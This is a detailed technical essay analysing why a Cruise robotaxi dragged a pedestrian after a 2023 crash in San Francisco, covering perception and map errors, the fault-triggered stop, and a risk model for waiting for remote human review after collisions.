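In Cruise's filing with the state utilities commission, Exponent traces the wrong impact location to the lidar. The collision detection system used object tracks that depended on lidar data, and just before contact only one of the woman's legs was in the lidar's view, raised and bent out toward the next lane. Koopman attributes the limited view to the car's bodywork, which blocks the area close to the bumper. The detections were inconsistent, the track did not match her real position, and the software placed her at the side of the car.

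Exponent's published text does not give the size of the error, but it could have been small. The woman lay in the left part of the lane and the left front wheel ran over her, so she was probably near the car's left front corner. There, a small position error is enough to make the car classify a frontal impact as a side impact. At 18.6 mph a car covers 2.7 feet in a tenth of a second, so a stored position that was out of date by that much could have put her next to the front wheel instead of ahead of the bumper. A track centered on her raised leg instead of her body would also have been off toward the side.

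Her leg was in the next lane to the left, where the Nissan was, so the software's false record probably placed her on the car's left. The pullover would have taken the car to the right, away from a person in that position. If the record did place her there, the maneuver looked fairly harmless given the data the software used to select it.

The wrong location also distorted the severity estimate. Notes from a Cruise meeting on the morning of October 3 contain a planned explanation for regulators: "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". The low rating more likely came from the car's software than from the remote assistance staff, to whom Quinn Emanuel's lawyers attributed it. A label from the staff can't be why the car moved, since the car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping. According to Luu's notes, Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote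 that same morning that the car had moved before the remote connection, and described a "low collision".

### No track of the woman underneath

The car did not track the woman after hitting her. Exponent found that the driving system briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but never classified or tracked them.

On October 3, an official from the federal vehicle safety regulator asked Cruise whether remote assistance could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, according to meeting notes that Quinn Emanuel reviewed. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, answered yes. The official asked whether the sensors could too, and Wood again answered yes. The second answer is defensible if it refers only to the sensors, because a camera picked up the pedestrian's legs and the detection software briefly did too. But it is misleading about the driving system, which formed no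 track, or lasting representation, of her from those readings.

The effect of a gap in the data depends on how the software treats it. Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978) describes treating anything a database does not list as false. For example, if an airline timetable lists no flight, readers assume there is none. The Cruise car behaved as though its list of tracked objects followed the same rule, so that it could move if nobody was listed underneath. It probably stored nothing equivalent to "the space under the car is empty", but it acted as if it had. This is an inference from the car's behavior, because Cruise blacked out most of the description of its planning system.

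Koopman's word "forgot" is therefore only partly right. The software still had a record of hitting something that it treated as a vulnerable road user, and it used that record, with the wrong location attached, to choose the pullover. But it had lost the pedestrian it had been tracking for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. As Koopman points out, it had no way to connect her with the thing the car was now driving over.

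It is also unclear whether the software could have represented someone under the car. The published options for the location of an impact were front, rear, left and right, but not underneath. Even a correct record would have shown only that the front of the car hit her, and the resulting emergency stop would have protected her even though the car stored nothing about where she ended up. Koopman suspects a similar limit earlier in the sequence, since the system apparently had no way to represent what would happen when the Nissan struck her. He warns designers that a model of the outside world will always have "simplifications and omissions".

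A former Cruise employee told Mathews that the cars couldn't see objects too close to the ground, and that staff joked about one running over the mayor's cat. This anonymous recollection is about the fleet in general, so it is weak evidence about this crash. It does fit Cruise's recall notice, in which the company wrote that the problem could arise with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. But a simple blind spot can't be the whole explanation, because the woman's legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout.

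### A wrong label on the lane edge

When the car first came to rest, it was already in the outermost lane, with the Nissan on its left and a bike lane marked off by flexible posts on its right. Even with a pullover selected, it could have stayed there if it had accepted the spot as a stopping place in that lane.

The software rejected the spot anyway because, according to Exponent, the semantic map had the wrong label for the outermost lane edge. The published text doesn't give the correct label or explain how the mistake arose. An obvious guess is that the bike lane led to the error, since a mapmaker or a labeling program could easily confuse the edge of the last car lane with the edge of the road.

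The car's error was about the street, and it could have occurred even if the car had located itself to the inch. News coverage blurred this point. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists "an error about where the car itself was" among the failures, which sounds like a navigation problem. The error was also there before the woman stepped off the curb. Any Cruise car using the same map would have had it at that intersection, but it would have done no harm until a car had to decide whether it could stop there.

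Koopman responds that mapping errors are inevitable and a driving system has to tolerate them. Streets change, and people sometimes mislabel them. A design is too fragile if one bad label can determine whether a car moves after hitting someone.

### Working parts, wrong records

Exponent found that no hardware or software fault contributed to the crash. It was looking for parts that had stopped working as designed, so its finding is consistent with the errors described above and does not excuse them. The lidar measured what was in its line of sight, and the collision software applied its method to the track it had.

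Cruise's recall notice supports this reading. It covered 950 copies of the driving software and estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise reviewed past driving data and ran simulations, and concluded that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened, according to Quinn Emanuel. If Cruise's estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision by then was between about 5 and 40 percent. One event isn't enough to refute the estimate, but it makes the optimistic end look doubtful.

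The car stopped dragging the woman because it diagnosed a failed wheel speed sensor, according to Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's report. That diagnosis was also wrong, although stopping happened to be the right action. The wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, as The Autopian, a website about cars, points out.

### Would recognizing her as a pedestrian have helped?

The software recognized the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan struck her. The car's failure to recognize what it had hit as a person may therefore partly explain why it drove on.

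But Exponent concludes that the car's failure to identify her did not contribute to what it did after the collision, because the response rule treated an unidentified object like a pedestrian. If the car had classified her correctly up to the moment of contact but still recorded a side impact, it would still have pulled over. Misclassifying her as a vehicle could have mattered, but there is no sign in the published text that this happened.

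Exponent's finding holds for the label itself, but may not hold for the better tracking that could have come with a better label. Classification and tracking became unreliable together, and Exponent describes them together when it explains how the software came to register an unknown object that it could not track accurately. In many perception systems, a stable class helps the software decide which new measurements belong to which object. If Cruise's system worked that way, better recognition might have produced a better track, and the software might then have located the impact at the front. Exponent does not examine this possibility in the published text.

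On Exponent's account, engineers would have to fix how the software recorded where on the car the impact occurred. If they accepted the easy explanation, they would instead train the software to recognize people in unusual positions. That could well help the car brake earlier, but it would not change how the car responded after the collision, because the rule for that response already assumed the worst about what the car had hit.

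### Correcting one error at a time

We can test how much each error mattered by correcting only that error and working out whether the car would still have moved. Exponent's findings settle some of these cases. The others require inference, partly because of the redactions.

| Correction | Would the car still have moved? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The software records a frontal impact | No, it would have made an emergency stop | Exponent states that the side determination led to a pullover instead |
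| The map has the right label for the lane edge | Probably not | Inferred from Exponent's reason why the software rejected the stopping place |
| The software starts to track the woman under the car after contact | Unknown | The published text does not explain how the planner treated an object there |
| The software classifies her as a pedestrian throughout | Yes | Exponent finds that classification did not affect the response |
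| The software does not register a false wheel sensor fault | Yes, and probably farther | Inferred from the programmed search of up to 100 feet for a place to stop |

The missing track is the hardest error to test because the errors were not independent. The software worked out the impact location from the tracks, so an accurate track just before contact would have corrected the location as well, and the car would have stayed put. If the track had appeared only afterward, while the car was braking, the software would already have recorded a side impact. The new track might still have blocked the pullover, depending on how the planner handled an object inside the car's own outline. Driving software often discards readings from that area because most of them are reflections from the car itself. Exponent says the failure to locate the pedestrian, both at impact and underneath the car, contributed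 to the movement, but not that correcting only the later failure would have prevented it.

According to the published description, the car moved because the software had selected a pullover and did not accept the place where the car had stopped. Removing either condition should have kept the car still. Yet Exponent calls the side-impact error the "root cause" and the map error a "contributing factor". Cruise goes further in its statement releasing the reports, calling the map error "not a leading cause" of the movement. That ranking has no clear basis if the question is what would have prevented the dragging on October 2, since a correct label on one lane edge would probably have been enough.

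A better reason to rank the side-impact error as more important to fix is that correcting it would have kept the car still in a wider range of circumstances. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes causal links that hold under many changes in the background from those that depend on the details. If the same crash had happened in the inner lane, a correct map would not have kept the car still, because the car would have had to cross a lane to finish pulling over. A correct record of a frontal impact would have kept it still in either lane. In the actual crash, a correct map would have prevented the dragging only by luck. The car would still have had a false belief about the impact, and Cruise might not have discovered the error.

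"Root cause" is a slightly misleading name for the side-impact error. Exponent writes that no single root cause explains the whole incident, and applies the term only to the car's movement after it first stopped. Even for that movement, the error was an intermediate step. It came from an inaccurate track, which came from inconsistent detections of a woman whom the lidar mostly could not reach. The label identifies where the software picked the wrong maneuver, but draws attention away from the rule that let the software rely so heavily on a single record.

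*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposed framework for auditing AI systems that control physical machines, classifies the failure to represent the pedestrian under the car as a perception problem and the pullover as a decision-making and control problem. This division is sensible, but it adds no evidence about the errors, because the analysis relies on the same public record, which was enough to answer only 51 of the framework's 159 audit questions.

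Cruise stated in its recall notice that with its updated collision detection software, the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. The claim is plausible, but the notice doesn't explain what the update changed. Cruise may have improved how the software located an impact, or it may have changed the rule so that the car stayed put after more kinds of collision. Only the first would confirm that correcting the location is enough to keep the car stationary. NHTSA, the federal regulator, repeated Cruise's claim in its *ODI Resume* (2025) when it closed its investigation in January 2025, and did not report a test of its own. By then Cruise had stopped operating, and no version of its driving software was running on public roads.

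## Evidence the car had and did not use

The car recorded a side impact at the moment of contact and did not correct that record in the next nine seconds. The initial error is easier to excuse than the failure to correct it, because the lidar had detected little more than a raised leg. After the impact, the car kept collecting data, much of which fitted a person under the wheels better than a side impact.

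| Time from contact (seconds) | Evidence | Where the car held it | What the car did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 to −2.0 | The Nissan hits a tracked pedestrian, and her track ends | Object tracking | Dropped the track |
| −0.41 to −0.25 | Something occupies the road ahead | Collision checker and planning | Braked and steered |
| 0.23 | The anti-lock brakes react as a wheel runs over her | Brake control | Nothing further that Exponent reports |
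| 0 to 8.8 | Her feet and lower legs are in view | Left side camera | Mostly failed to detect them |
| After 0, exact time unpublished | The software briefly detects her legs | Perception | Gave them no class and no track |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to her body's resistance | Wheel control | Kept going |
| 5.8 | One wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | Fault monitoring | Stopped for a supposed fault |

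The car started moving again at 1.83 seconds. It could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by using the evidence it had before then. Later evidence could only have helped it stop sooner.

### Before the car moved

The robotaxi's earliest evidence was its record of the pedestrian. Its software had tracked her for more than half a minute, and a camera captured the Nissan hitting her. Less than three seconds later, the robotaxi hit something it could not identify. Since the missing pedestrian could not have simply disappeared, she was the natural candidate. Koopman argues that this history alone should have kept the robotaxi stopped until remote staff overrode the hold. Inferring that it might have hit her required no better sensors, only a record that she had been nearby and that the robotaxi had not detected her leaving.

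The car also had data suggesting a frontal impact, since it had braked for occupied space ahead. A quarter of a second later, its collision detection system identified a side impact. This mismatch was a reason to doubt the side impact, although the two records don't strictly contradict each other. The car was also steering slightly to the right, and a car that swerves around an obstacle may still clip it with its side. Exponent's published text mentions no step that compared the two records.

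At 0.23 seconds, the left front wheel ran over the woman and set off the anti-lock brakes, which ease the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock. This is weak evidence on its own, because anti-lock brakes often activate during hard braking, but a jolt at the same moment would make it stronger. According to Cruise's filing with the state utilities commission, a colleague asked Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, in the early hours of October 3 whether the pedestrian had been under the car as it kept moving. Wood believed so, and added that the car's video "can be seen moving vertically". Nothing in the published text suggests that the car's software used this movement as evidence.

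The plainest evidence was footage from the left wide-angle camera, which showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs, but Exponent does not say when, so the detection may have come before the car moved again or only during the dragging.

Koopman suspects that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car. That would explain why the software did not classify the pedestrian's legs, but not fully why it did not track them, because it could register objects without identifying them. Tracking programs commonly require several matching detections before they start a track, since isolated ones are often noise, and a leg seen only briefly could easily produce too few. Exponent's published text does not establish which explanation is right.

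### Why the record never changed

The collision detection system used earlier object tracks to locate an impact, so an anti-lock event or a glimpse of a leg came too late to affect the result. The published description includes no later step in which the software reconsidered the result, and this is probably the main reason the false record survived.

Cruise blacked out the list of data and hardware that fed the collision detection system, so an outside reader cannot tell whether that system received the anti-lock signal. Cruise also blacked out nearly all of about seven pages on the car's behavior after contact. Those pages may well explain what happened to the leg detection and whether the planning system checked for obstacles before the car set off.

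Each signal also had an innocent explanation, and the signals arose in different parts of the car. Weak signals can still amount to strong evidence if a system combines them. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the odds of a person being underneath after a collision with an unidentified object are 1 to 20. Suppose also that an anti-lock event just after impact is 5 times as likely if a wheel has run over someone as if it has not, and that a brief detection of something leg-shaped beside the car is 10 times as likely. If the two signals are otherwise independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50, to 5 to 2, or a probability of about 71 percent. Either signal alone would have left the odds below even.

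That calculation needs a component that receives both signals and can represent the possibility that a person is under the car. The published description includes no such component. The brakes treated the anti-lock event as a traction problem, and the perception software treated the legs as a brief detection.

### A stop for the wrong reason

Two seconds into the dragging, traction control reacted because, in Exponent's words, the pedestrian was "physically resisting the motion of the vehicle". Traction control slows a driven wheel that is spinning too fast for the car's speed. Koopman reads Exponent's graph as showing the left front wheel turning at perhaps 20 mph, while the car never exceeded 7.7 mph.

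A camera frame from 3.4 seconds after contact shows the woman's leg around the left rear wheel, whose rotation increasingly differed from that of the other three. By 5.8 seconds after contact, the accumulated difference was large enough to put the car into a degraded state, and the car began to stop, ending the maneuver.

Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. If it had braked from its top speed of 7.7 mph as hard as it did after the collision, it would have stopped in less than one second. Koopman concludes that the car slowed gradually, as Cruise's definition of the fourth degraded state prescribes.

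When DMV officials asked on October 16 why the car had moved, Cruise answered that the collision had triggered one minimal risk condition and that another "was triggered with pedestrian underneath the AV". This correctly described where the pedestrian was, but a listener could easily have wrongly concluded that the car stopped because of her.

The estimate that the pullover could have continued for 100 feet comes from a remark attributed to Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, at a meeting on the afternoon after the crash. Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because its programming let it keep looking for a stopping place for as much as 100 feet, or a whole block. A block in that part of San Francisco is several times longer than 100 feet. The figure is also the limit of the search, and the car might have accepted an earlier spot. If it had gone the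 full 100 feet, it would have dragged the pedestrian five times as far as it did.

The stop is some evidence for independent monitors, which check a system using data that its main calculations don't depend on. The wheel monitor used no object tracks and no semantic map, so errors in those could not affect it. It halted the car even though the false record of a side impact had not been corrected. Koopman lists the degraded state among the things that went right, which is fair because it limited the harm.

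But the result depended heavily on luck. If the woman's body had been caught between the wheels without touching them, the wheels might have turned evenly all the way to the curb. The fault's ranking also mattered, because a fault one level milder, in the third degraded state, calls for the car to pull over, which it was already doing. The monitor reacted only after four seconds of dragging because it was built to detect faults in the car, not trapped people.

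A monitor built for this hazard would treat unexpected resistance differently after a collision. A spinning wheel usually means a slippery road, but if the car has just hit a possible pedestrian, it could mean that someone is caught underneath. The traction control event at 3.8 seconds would have been enough for such a monitor to stop the car two seconds sooner. The dragging had already begun by then, so the monitor would be at best a backup for a check made before the car moves.

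### The human driver and the missing sensor

Exponent spends only one sentence comparing the car with a human driver after the impact. It concludes that an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving any farther. Exponent cites no research for this, although it cites plenty on reaction times. The finding is still persuasive because it goes against the client's interests and assumes little about the driver, who would not need to identify or locate what the car had hit.

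Some human drivers fall short of that standard, as the Nissan's driver did by fleeing. But a driver who flees has usually noticed the collision, and the comparison here is about what a driver could work out, not how decently drivers behave.

Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard, judging the car sometimes as a highly capable robot, sometimes as an immature one, and sometimes against an ordinary person. The complaint has some merit. If the standard is a human driver throughout, the car did about as well as most people would have in the seconds before it hit the pedestrian, and much worse in the seconds after. Cruise can't fairly cite the first half of that comparison and leave out the second.

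One defense of the car is that it had no sensors underneath. Industry experts told Mission Local (2025) that robotaxis lack such sensors because dirt would quickly stop them working. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought their absence had contributed to the Cruise crash.

The car probably could not see underneath itself, but human drivers cannot see under their cars either. They remember who was in front of them, feel the wheel go over something, and get out to look. A person in the taxi's place could have suspected that the woman was underneath without seeing any part of her. Koopman also points out that this car did have a view of her through its side camera. The lack of a view underneath would be a stronger defense if the victim had been completely hidden, though even then the car would have had the pedestrian's disappearance and the anti-lock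 event as evidence.

The experts were speaking after a driverless Waymo ran over KitKat, a well-known shop cat, in San Francisco on October 27, 2025. Waymo first said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". That December, Mission Local (2025) described security video that shows the cat under the stopped car for about 25 seconds, with a woman crouching by the front tire to coax it out. The car drove off within seconds of her stepping back. A driver who saw someone reaching under the car would have had good reason to wait, even without seeing the cat.

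Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Mission Local that robotaxis have no "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, because they "don't have a memory". Her claim about memory is too broad, because an object track is a kind of memory, and Cruise's software kept one of the pedestrian for 36 seconds before dropping it. It is unknown whether Waymo's software ever detected the cat, because the company did not respond to requests for video from the car.

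### Remembering people who are out of sight

Ordinary training methods may teach driving software to lose track of road users it can no longer see. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30 percent of the road users in nuScenes, a widely used set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, are completely hidden at any given moment. The standard scoring leaves hidden road users out and counts a prediction that one is there as a false alarm, so a program that keeps track of a pedestrian behind a van scores worse than one that doesn't.

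The researchers' system carries its estimate of each road user forward from the previous moment without using the camera images. It then makes a second estimate from the current images and keeps whichever has the higher confidence. The researchers also filled in the missing positions of hidden road users in the training data, which raised the number of labeled positions from 932,000 to 1.33 million.

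The system scored 0.249 for detecting hidden road users, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.421 for visible ones. The program it was built on had scored 0 for hidden road users. The improvement depended on both the new labels and the new memory stage. Training the older program on the new labels raised its score to only 0.021, and adding the memory stage without those labels left it at 0.

Papais and colleagues also tested 600 samples in which a hidden road user's future path came within 12 meters of the car's planned path. Their system roughly halved how often the planned path led to a collision. They scored these plans against recorded drives, so the software never controlled a car. A plan that looks safe against a recording may work less well when other people react to it.

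The method would only partly have solved the problem in San Francisco. Its training data rest on the assumption that hidden road users keep moving fairly smoothly, and the researchers warn that remembered positions can go stale. Another car had just thrown the woman abruptly into the next lane, so the system might well have put her in the wrong place. Even so, a record of a missing pedestrian somewhere nearby would have given the car grounds to wait, provided its rules used that record.

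Errors of position matter more once the car is moving. *iSEE* (2026) describes a program that learns to follow hidden objects without human labels, and illustrates five ways the program's predictions fail. The program may predict that an object moved in the wrong direction, that it moved when it stayed still, or that it stayed still when it moved. It may also draw the object's outline too small, or follow the wrong object from the start.

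Assuming that a moving object has stayed where it was last detected would be especially dangerous when the object is a person trapped under the car. She moves with the car, so a program that made this assumption would soon place her behind it, and its map would show clear road ahead while the dragging continued.

### Checking the ground beside and beneath the car

At a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians in places the software had missed, including underneath. According to Changing Lanes' newsletter article *The Death of KitKat*, neither Waymo nor Zoox, another robotaxi company, had publicly announced dedicated sensors under the vehicle since the Cruise crash, as far as its author knew. That is weak evidence about what the cars carry, because companies do not announce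 every sensor.

Factory robots have a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) notes that lidar and ultrasonic sensors often miss small objects near a robot's base. One of its remedies is to project a stripe of laser light across the floor near the robot and look for breaks in the line, which show only that something is there.

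Detecting a break in the line might be enough for a car that has just hit someone. The software wouldn't have to classify or track an object, the two steps at which Cruise's software failed with the woman's legs. The method would be harder to use on a street than on a factory floor, because sunlight can wash out the stripe, potholes can break it, and dirt would still be a problem.

Another approach is to keep the existing sensors and record which ground they have covered. *Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering* (2025) describes a planner that starts with a field-of-view map, which marks each point around the car 1 if the sensors can see it and 0 if it is in a blind spot. As the car moves, the planner updates a second map of the ground that remains unchecked, and it rejects any path that crosses that ground. Ground with no detected objects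 therefore counts as clear only if the sensors have checked it, whereas the Cruise car treated unchecked ground as clear.

The method appears to start with the area immediately around the car already marked as checked. That makes sense for ordinary parking and turning, because otherwise the car could never leave its starting position. To help after a collision that may have involved a pedestrian, the planner would have to be changed to treat the ground beneath and beside the car as unchecked, and to keep the car still until a sensor or a person confirmed that the area was clear.

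## Moving or staying put when the model may be wrong

The pullover maneuver was meant to get a stopped car out of the road, but a car that waits for someone to check the ground around it has to stay there. After its first stop on October 2, the Cruise car could drag someone if it moved or be hit by another vehicle if it stayed. Exponent reviewed the documents in which Cruise justified its criteria for pullover areas, but Cruise blacked out the details in its filing with the state utilities commission, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers ever compared the two risks.

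### The break-even probability

Suppose a car has just stopped after a collision. Let *p* be the chance that a person is under or against it. Let *D* be the added harm that moving would do to that person, and *B* the expected harm of waiting, which comes mostly from the chance of a second crash.

Moving straight away has an expected harm of *p* × *D*, since it hurts somebody only if somebody is there. Waiting has an expected harm of *B*. Moving is therefore better only if *p* × *D* is less than *B*, which is the same as

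*p* < *B*/*D*

The ratio *B*/*D* is usually small, because a second crash during a short wait is unlikely and dragging a person is very harmful. If *D* is a thousand times as large as *B*, moving is the better choice only when the chance that nobody is there exceeds 99.9 percent. The published description of Cruise's rule includes nothing that corresponds to *p*. The software recorded a side impact and chose the pullover as if that record were certain to be correct.

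This example covers two kinds of road, and all its numbers are invented. Harm is measured in severe injuries, and the wait lasts one minute.

| | Quiet city street | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another vehicle hits the stopped car | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Severe injuries per such crash | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| *B*, expected harm of waiting | 0.000005 | 0.0025 |
| *D*, added harm of moving if a person is there | 0.5 | 0.5 |
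| *B*/*D*, the break-even value of *p* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |

On these numbers, the break-even chance that someone is trapped under the car is 500 times as high on the freeway as on the city street. If another driver has just scraped the car's door on the freeway, the chance that a pedestrian is underneath might be 1 in 10,000. That is well below the break-even value, so the car should move.

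Suppose the car has hit something it can't identify, and the chance that a person is there is 1 in 20. On the city street, that chance is 5,000 times the break-even value, so the car should stay where it is even if the guesses about second crashes are off by a factor of a thousand. On the freeway, it is only ten times the break-even value. Waiting is still better for the first minute, but if the danger builds up steadily, a ten-minute wait would do as much expected harm as moving, so someone needs to look at the scene well before then.

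The inequality leaves out some risks. Moving carries some risk even when nobody is underneath, because the crash may have damaged the car or the car may misjudge the traffic it pulls into. This favors waiting. But a second crash could push the stopped car over the person underneath, which favors moving. That risk hardly matters on the quiet street, where a second crash is so unlikely, but it is serious on the freeway.

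### What injury records can supply

*D* has to remain a guess, because published statistics do not seem to include an injury rate for people dragged when a stopped car moved again. The closest large dataset covers pedestrians who were lying in the road when a vehicle hit them. *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road* uses seven years of Japanese police records, in which 797 of 2,452 such pedestrians died, or about one in three. Fewer than 3 percent of all the injured or killed pedestrians in the same records died.

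These figures probably overstate the danger of a slow pullover. Most of the collisions with people on the ground happened at night and in rural areas, and the vehicle was usually driving straight ahead, presumably at normal road speed. The figures also measure all the harm from being run over, whereas *D* covers only the harm added by further movement. But they suggest that a person on the ground is in much more danger from a vehicle than someone standing.

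The way run-over injuries happen is another reason to think *D* is large. A forensic case report, *Rare Run-Over Clinical Case. Evisceration of the Intestines through the Wrist*, lists four ways a vehicle injures someone it runs over: the wheels strike the body, the wheels rub against it, the body scrapes along the road, and the wheel squeezes the body against the pavement. Only the squeezing continues while the car is stopped. Driving off restarts the other three and may roll a wheel over a part of the body it missed the first time.

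Small vehicles can also kill people by running them over. *Case analysis and finite element analysis of adult head skull fractures* includes six people run over by light vehicles, all of whom died. These cases don't show how often such accidents are fatal, because a forensic series of skull fractures leaves out people who were only bruised.

Staying still can also harm someone who is already pinned under the car. If a wheel or the underbody presses on their chest, they may be unable to breathe. *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall* reports that this kind of asphyxia typically begins two to five minutes after the compression starts. Waiting several minutes is therefore much more dangerous than waiting several seconds, and the car's operator should use that time to get help.

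The car still shouldn't roll off the person by itself after two minutes. Software that hasn't located the person can't predict whether rolling forward would take a wheel off the chest or put one on the head. Someone has to look, and rescuers may need to lift the car instead.

The harm of waiting is no easier to measure. Crash reports show that other drivers hit stationary robotaxis. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report to the federal regulator, describes a Waymo car that was stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in February 2026 when a car came up from behind and the two collided. One person had a minor injury. Calculating a rate from such cases would require knowing how many minutes robotaxis spend stopped in traffic, which isn't in the report. The rate at red lights could also understate the risk of stopping in the middle of a block, because drivers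 expect cars to stop at lights but may not expect one there.

On October 2, *B* was low because the speed limit was 25 mph, the Cruise car was empty, and it had already reached the outermost lane. The car had no passengers to injure, although people in a vehicle that hit it could still get hurt. Moving is hard to justify with any plausible value of *B* for that street, unless *p* was tiny.

### Rare per mile, but not after a collision

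In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that one such collision occurs every 10 million to 100 million miles, which seems to make *p* tiny. The company spent about three weeks on the review behind this estimate, but did not publish the number of collisions it found or the assumptions in its simulations. The tenfold range suggests that Cruise was quite unsure.

According to Quinn Emanuel, the crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Five million miles should produce an average of 0.05 such collisions at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and 0.5 at one per 10 million. If the collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. The chance is therefore about 5 percent at the low rate and 39 percent at the high one.

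The chance of exactly one crash in five million miles is about 4.8 percent at the low rate and 30 percent at the high rate, so Cruise's record of one crash is about six times as likely if the high rate is correct. This is moderate evidence for the high end of Cruise's range, but it isn't an independent test, because Cruise knew about the crash when it made the estimate.

Even a collision this rare would happen regularly in a large enough fleet. Waymo's robotaxis were driving more than four million miles a week in early 2026. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet of that size would have one of these collisions every 2.5 to 25 weeks. There is no evidence that Waymo's software has the same defect.

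Koopman reports that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the crash an "extremely rare event" when Cruise decided to keep its cars on the road. In his shorter paper, Koopman replies that infrequent accidents account for most of the harm on public roads, which is why statisticians commonly count deaths per 100 million miles. A rare event can still pose an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe.

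Another problem with using a rate per mile is that the software chooses between stopping and pulling over only after it has registered a collision. So *p* has to be the chance that a person is there *given that the car has just hit something*, which excludes nearly all the uneventful miles.

Suppose, again with an invented number, that a Cruise car registered a side collision with a presumed pedestrian once every 500,000 miles and then pulled over. Most of these might be false alarms or knocks from shopping carts. Cruise cars would make 200 such pullovers in 100 million miles. If one of them endangered a person, as at the optimistic end of Cruise's estimate, *p* would be 1 in 200. If ten did, as at the pessimistic end, *p* would be 1 in 20. Both are far above the break-even value of 1 in 100,000 for the quiet street in the earlier example.

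Pulling over would be the better choice on that street only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 such pullovers endangered a person. For the rate to be that low, the software would have to register a side collision with a presumed pedestrian more than once every 1,000 miles at the optimistic end of Cruise's estimate, and more than once every 100 miles at the pessimistic end.

*Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians* notes that collisions with pedestrians have made up a significant portion, and sometimes the majority, of injury and fatal collisions in the dense urban areas where companies are deploying robotaxis. This share can't be used directly as *p* because it covers only serious collisions, not every bump a sensor might register. It does show why a car in a city should take seriously the possibility that a pedestrian is involved after a hard impact.

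The evidence from that night would have raised *p* further, because the car had been tracking a pedestrian who disappeared just before the impact.

### Waiting for a human to look

Waiting is much more useful if someone uses the time to check whether a person is there. If *q* is the chance that a remote worker notices a trapped person before letting the car move, waiting for the worker prevents an expected harm of *p* × *q* × *D*. Waiting is better than moving at once if that harm exceeds *B*.

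If *p* is 1 in 20, *D* is 0.5 and the worker notices four trapped people out of five, waiting prevents an expected 0.02 severe injuries. That is 4,000 times the expected harm from a one-minute wait on the city street, and eight times that on the freeway. Waiting is therefore worthwhile even if the worker isn't especially reliable.

As Koopman points out, the car requested guidance after the collision on October 2. It didn't wait for an answer, and moved again about 0.05 seconds after stopping. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to its video and audio within about five seconds of the impact, when the dragging was already under way. According to an interviewer's notes in the filing, one later described hearing the bumps, and another saw the car "already pulling over to the side".

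The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. If it had stayed still for about three more seconds, it would have been connected to a staff member, who would then have needed more time to understand the scene. The car also sent a three-second clip of the collision within seconds, which should have made the situation fairly clear, and one of its side cameras had the woman's legs in view. The public record doesn't establish which camera views the staff had in those first moments, but a worker who had just seen the collision would have had an obvious reason to keep the car still.

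Koopman concludes in the longer paper that a "brief wait for remote assistance seems justified" regardless of public pressure to keep roads clear. In the shorter one, he writes that while the technology is still immature, it seems unwise to let a computer move a car after an injury crash without input from a human driver or a very fast response from a remote one. If nobody answers, the first position might let the car move after a brief wait, while the second, stricter one would require it to stay. The stricter rule is better when the car may have hit a pedestrian, because a lack of response from remote staff in Arizona is no evidence that the ground is clear.

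Remote staff could also have called for help. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the city's emergency services, even though the remote staff clearly knew that the car had hit a pedestrian. Two minutes passed before a bystander called, a delay that could have been fatal for someone with a wheel on their chest. Firefighters and police arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

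### Objections to waiting

#### Delay

A remote worker sees the scene slightly late. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' use of remote staff, gives average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. It also cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

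That delay is a good reason to be careful about letting people steer cars over a phone network, but a weak reason not to ask them for permission to move. A stopped car won't drift into anything while the signal travels, and half a second adds very little to a one-minute wait. The worker takes longer than that to look and think, but the one-minute wait in the example already allows for it.

#### Staffing

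Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They could not watch every car, but they would need to respond only after collisions that might involve a person. At the invented rate of one such collision per 500,000 miles, Waymo's four million weekly miles would produce eight calls a week. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, there would be about five calls an hour across the whole fleet.

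The harder requirement is having someone free immediately. A company could do this by answering collision calls before routine questions, such as how to get around a parked truck.

#### Lost connections

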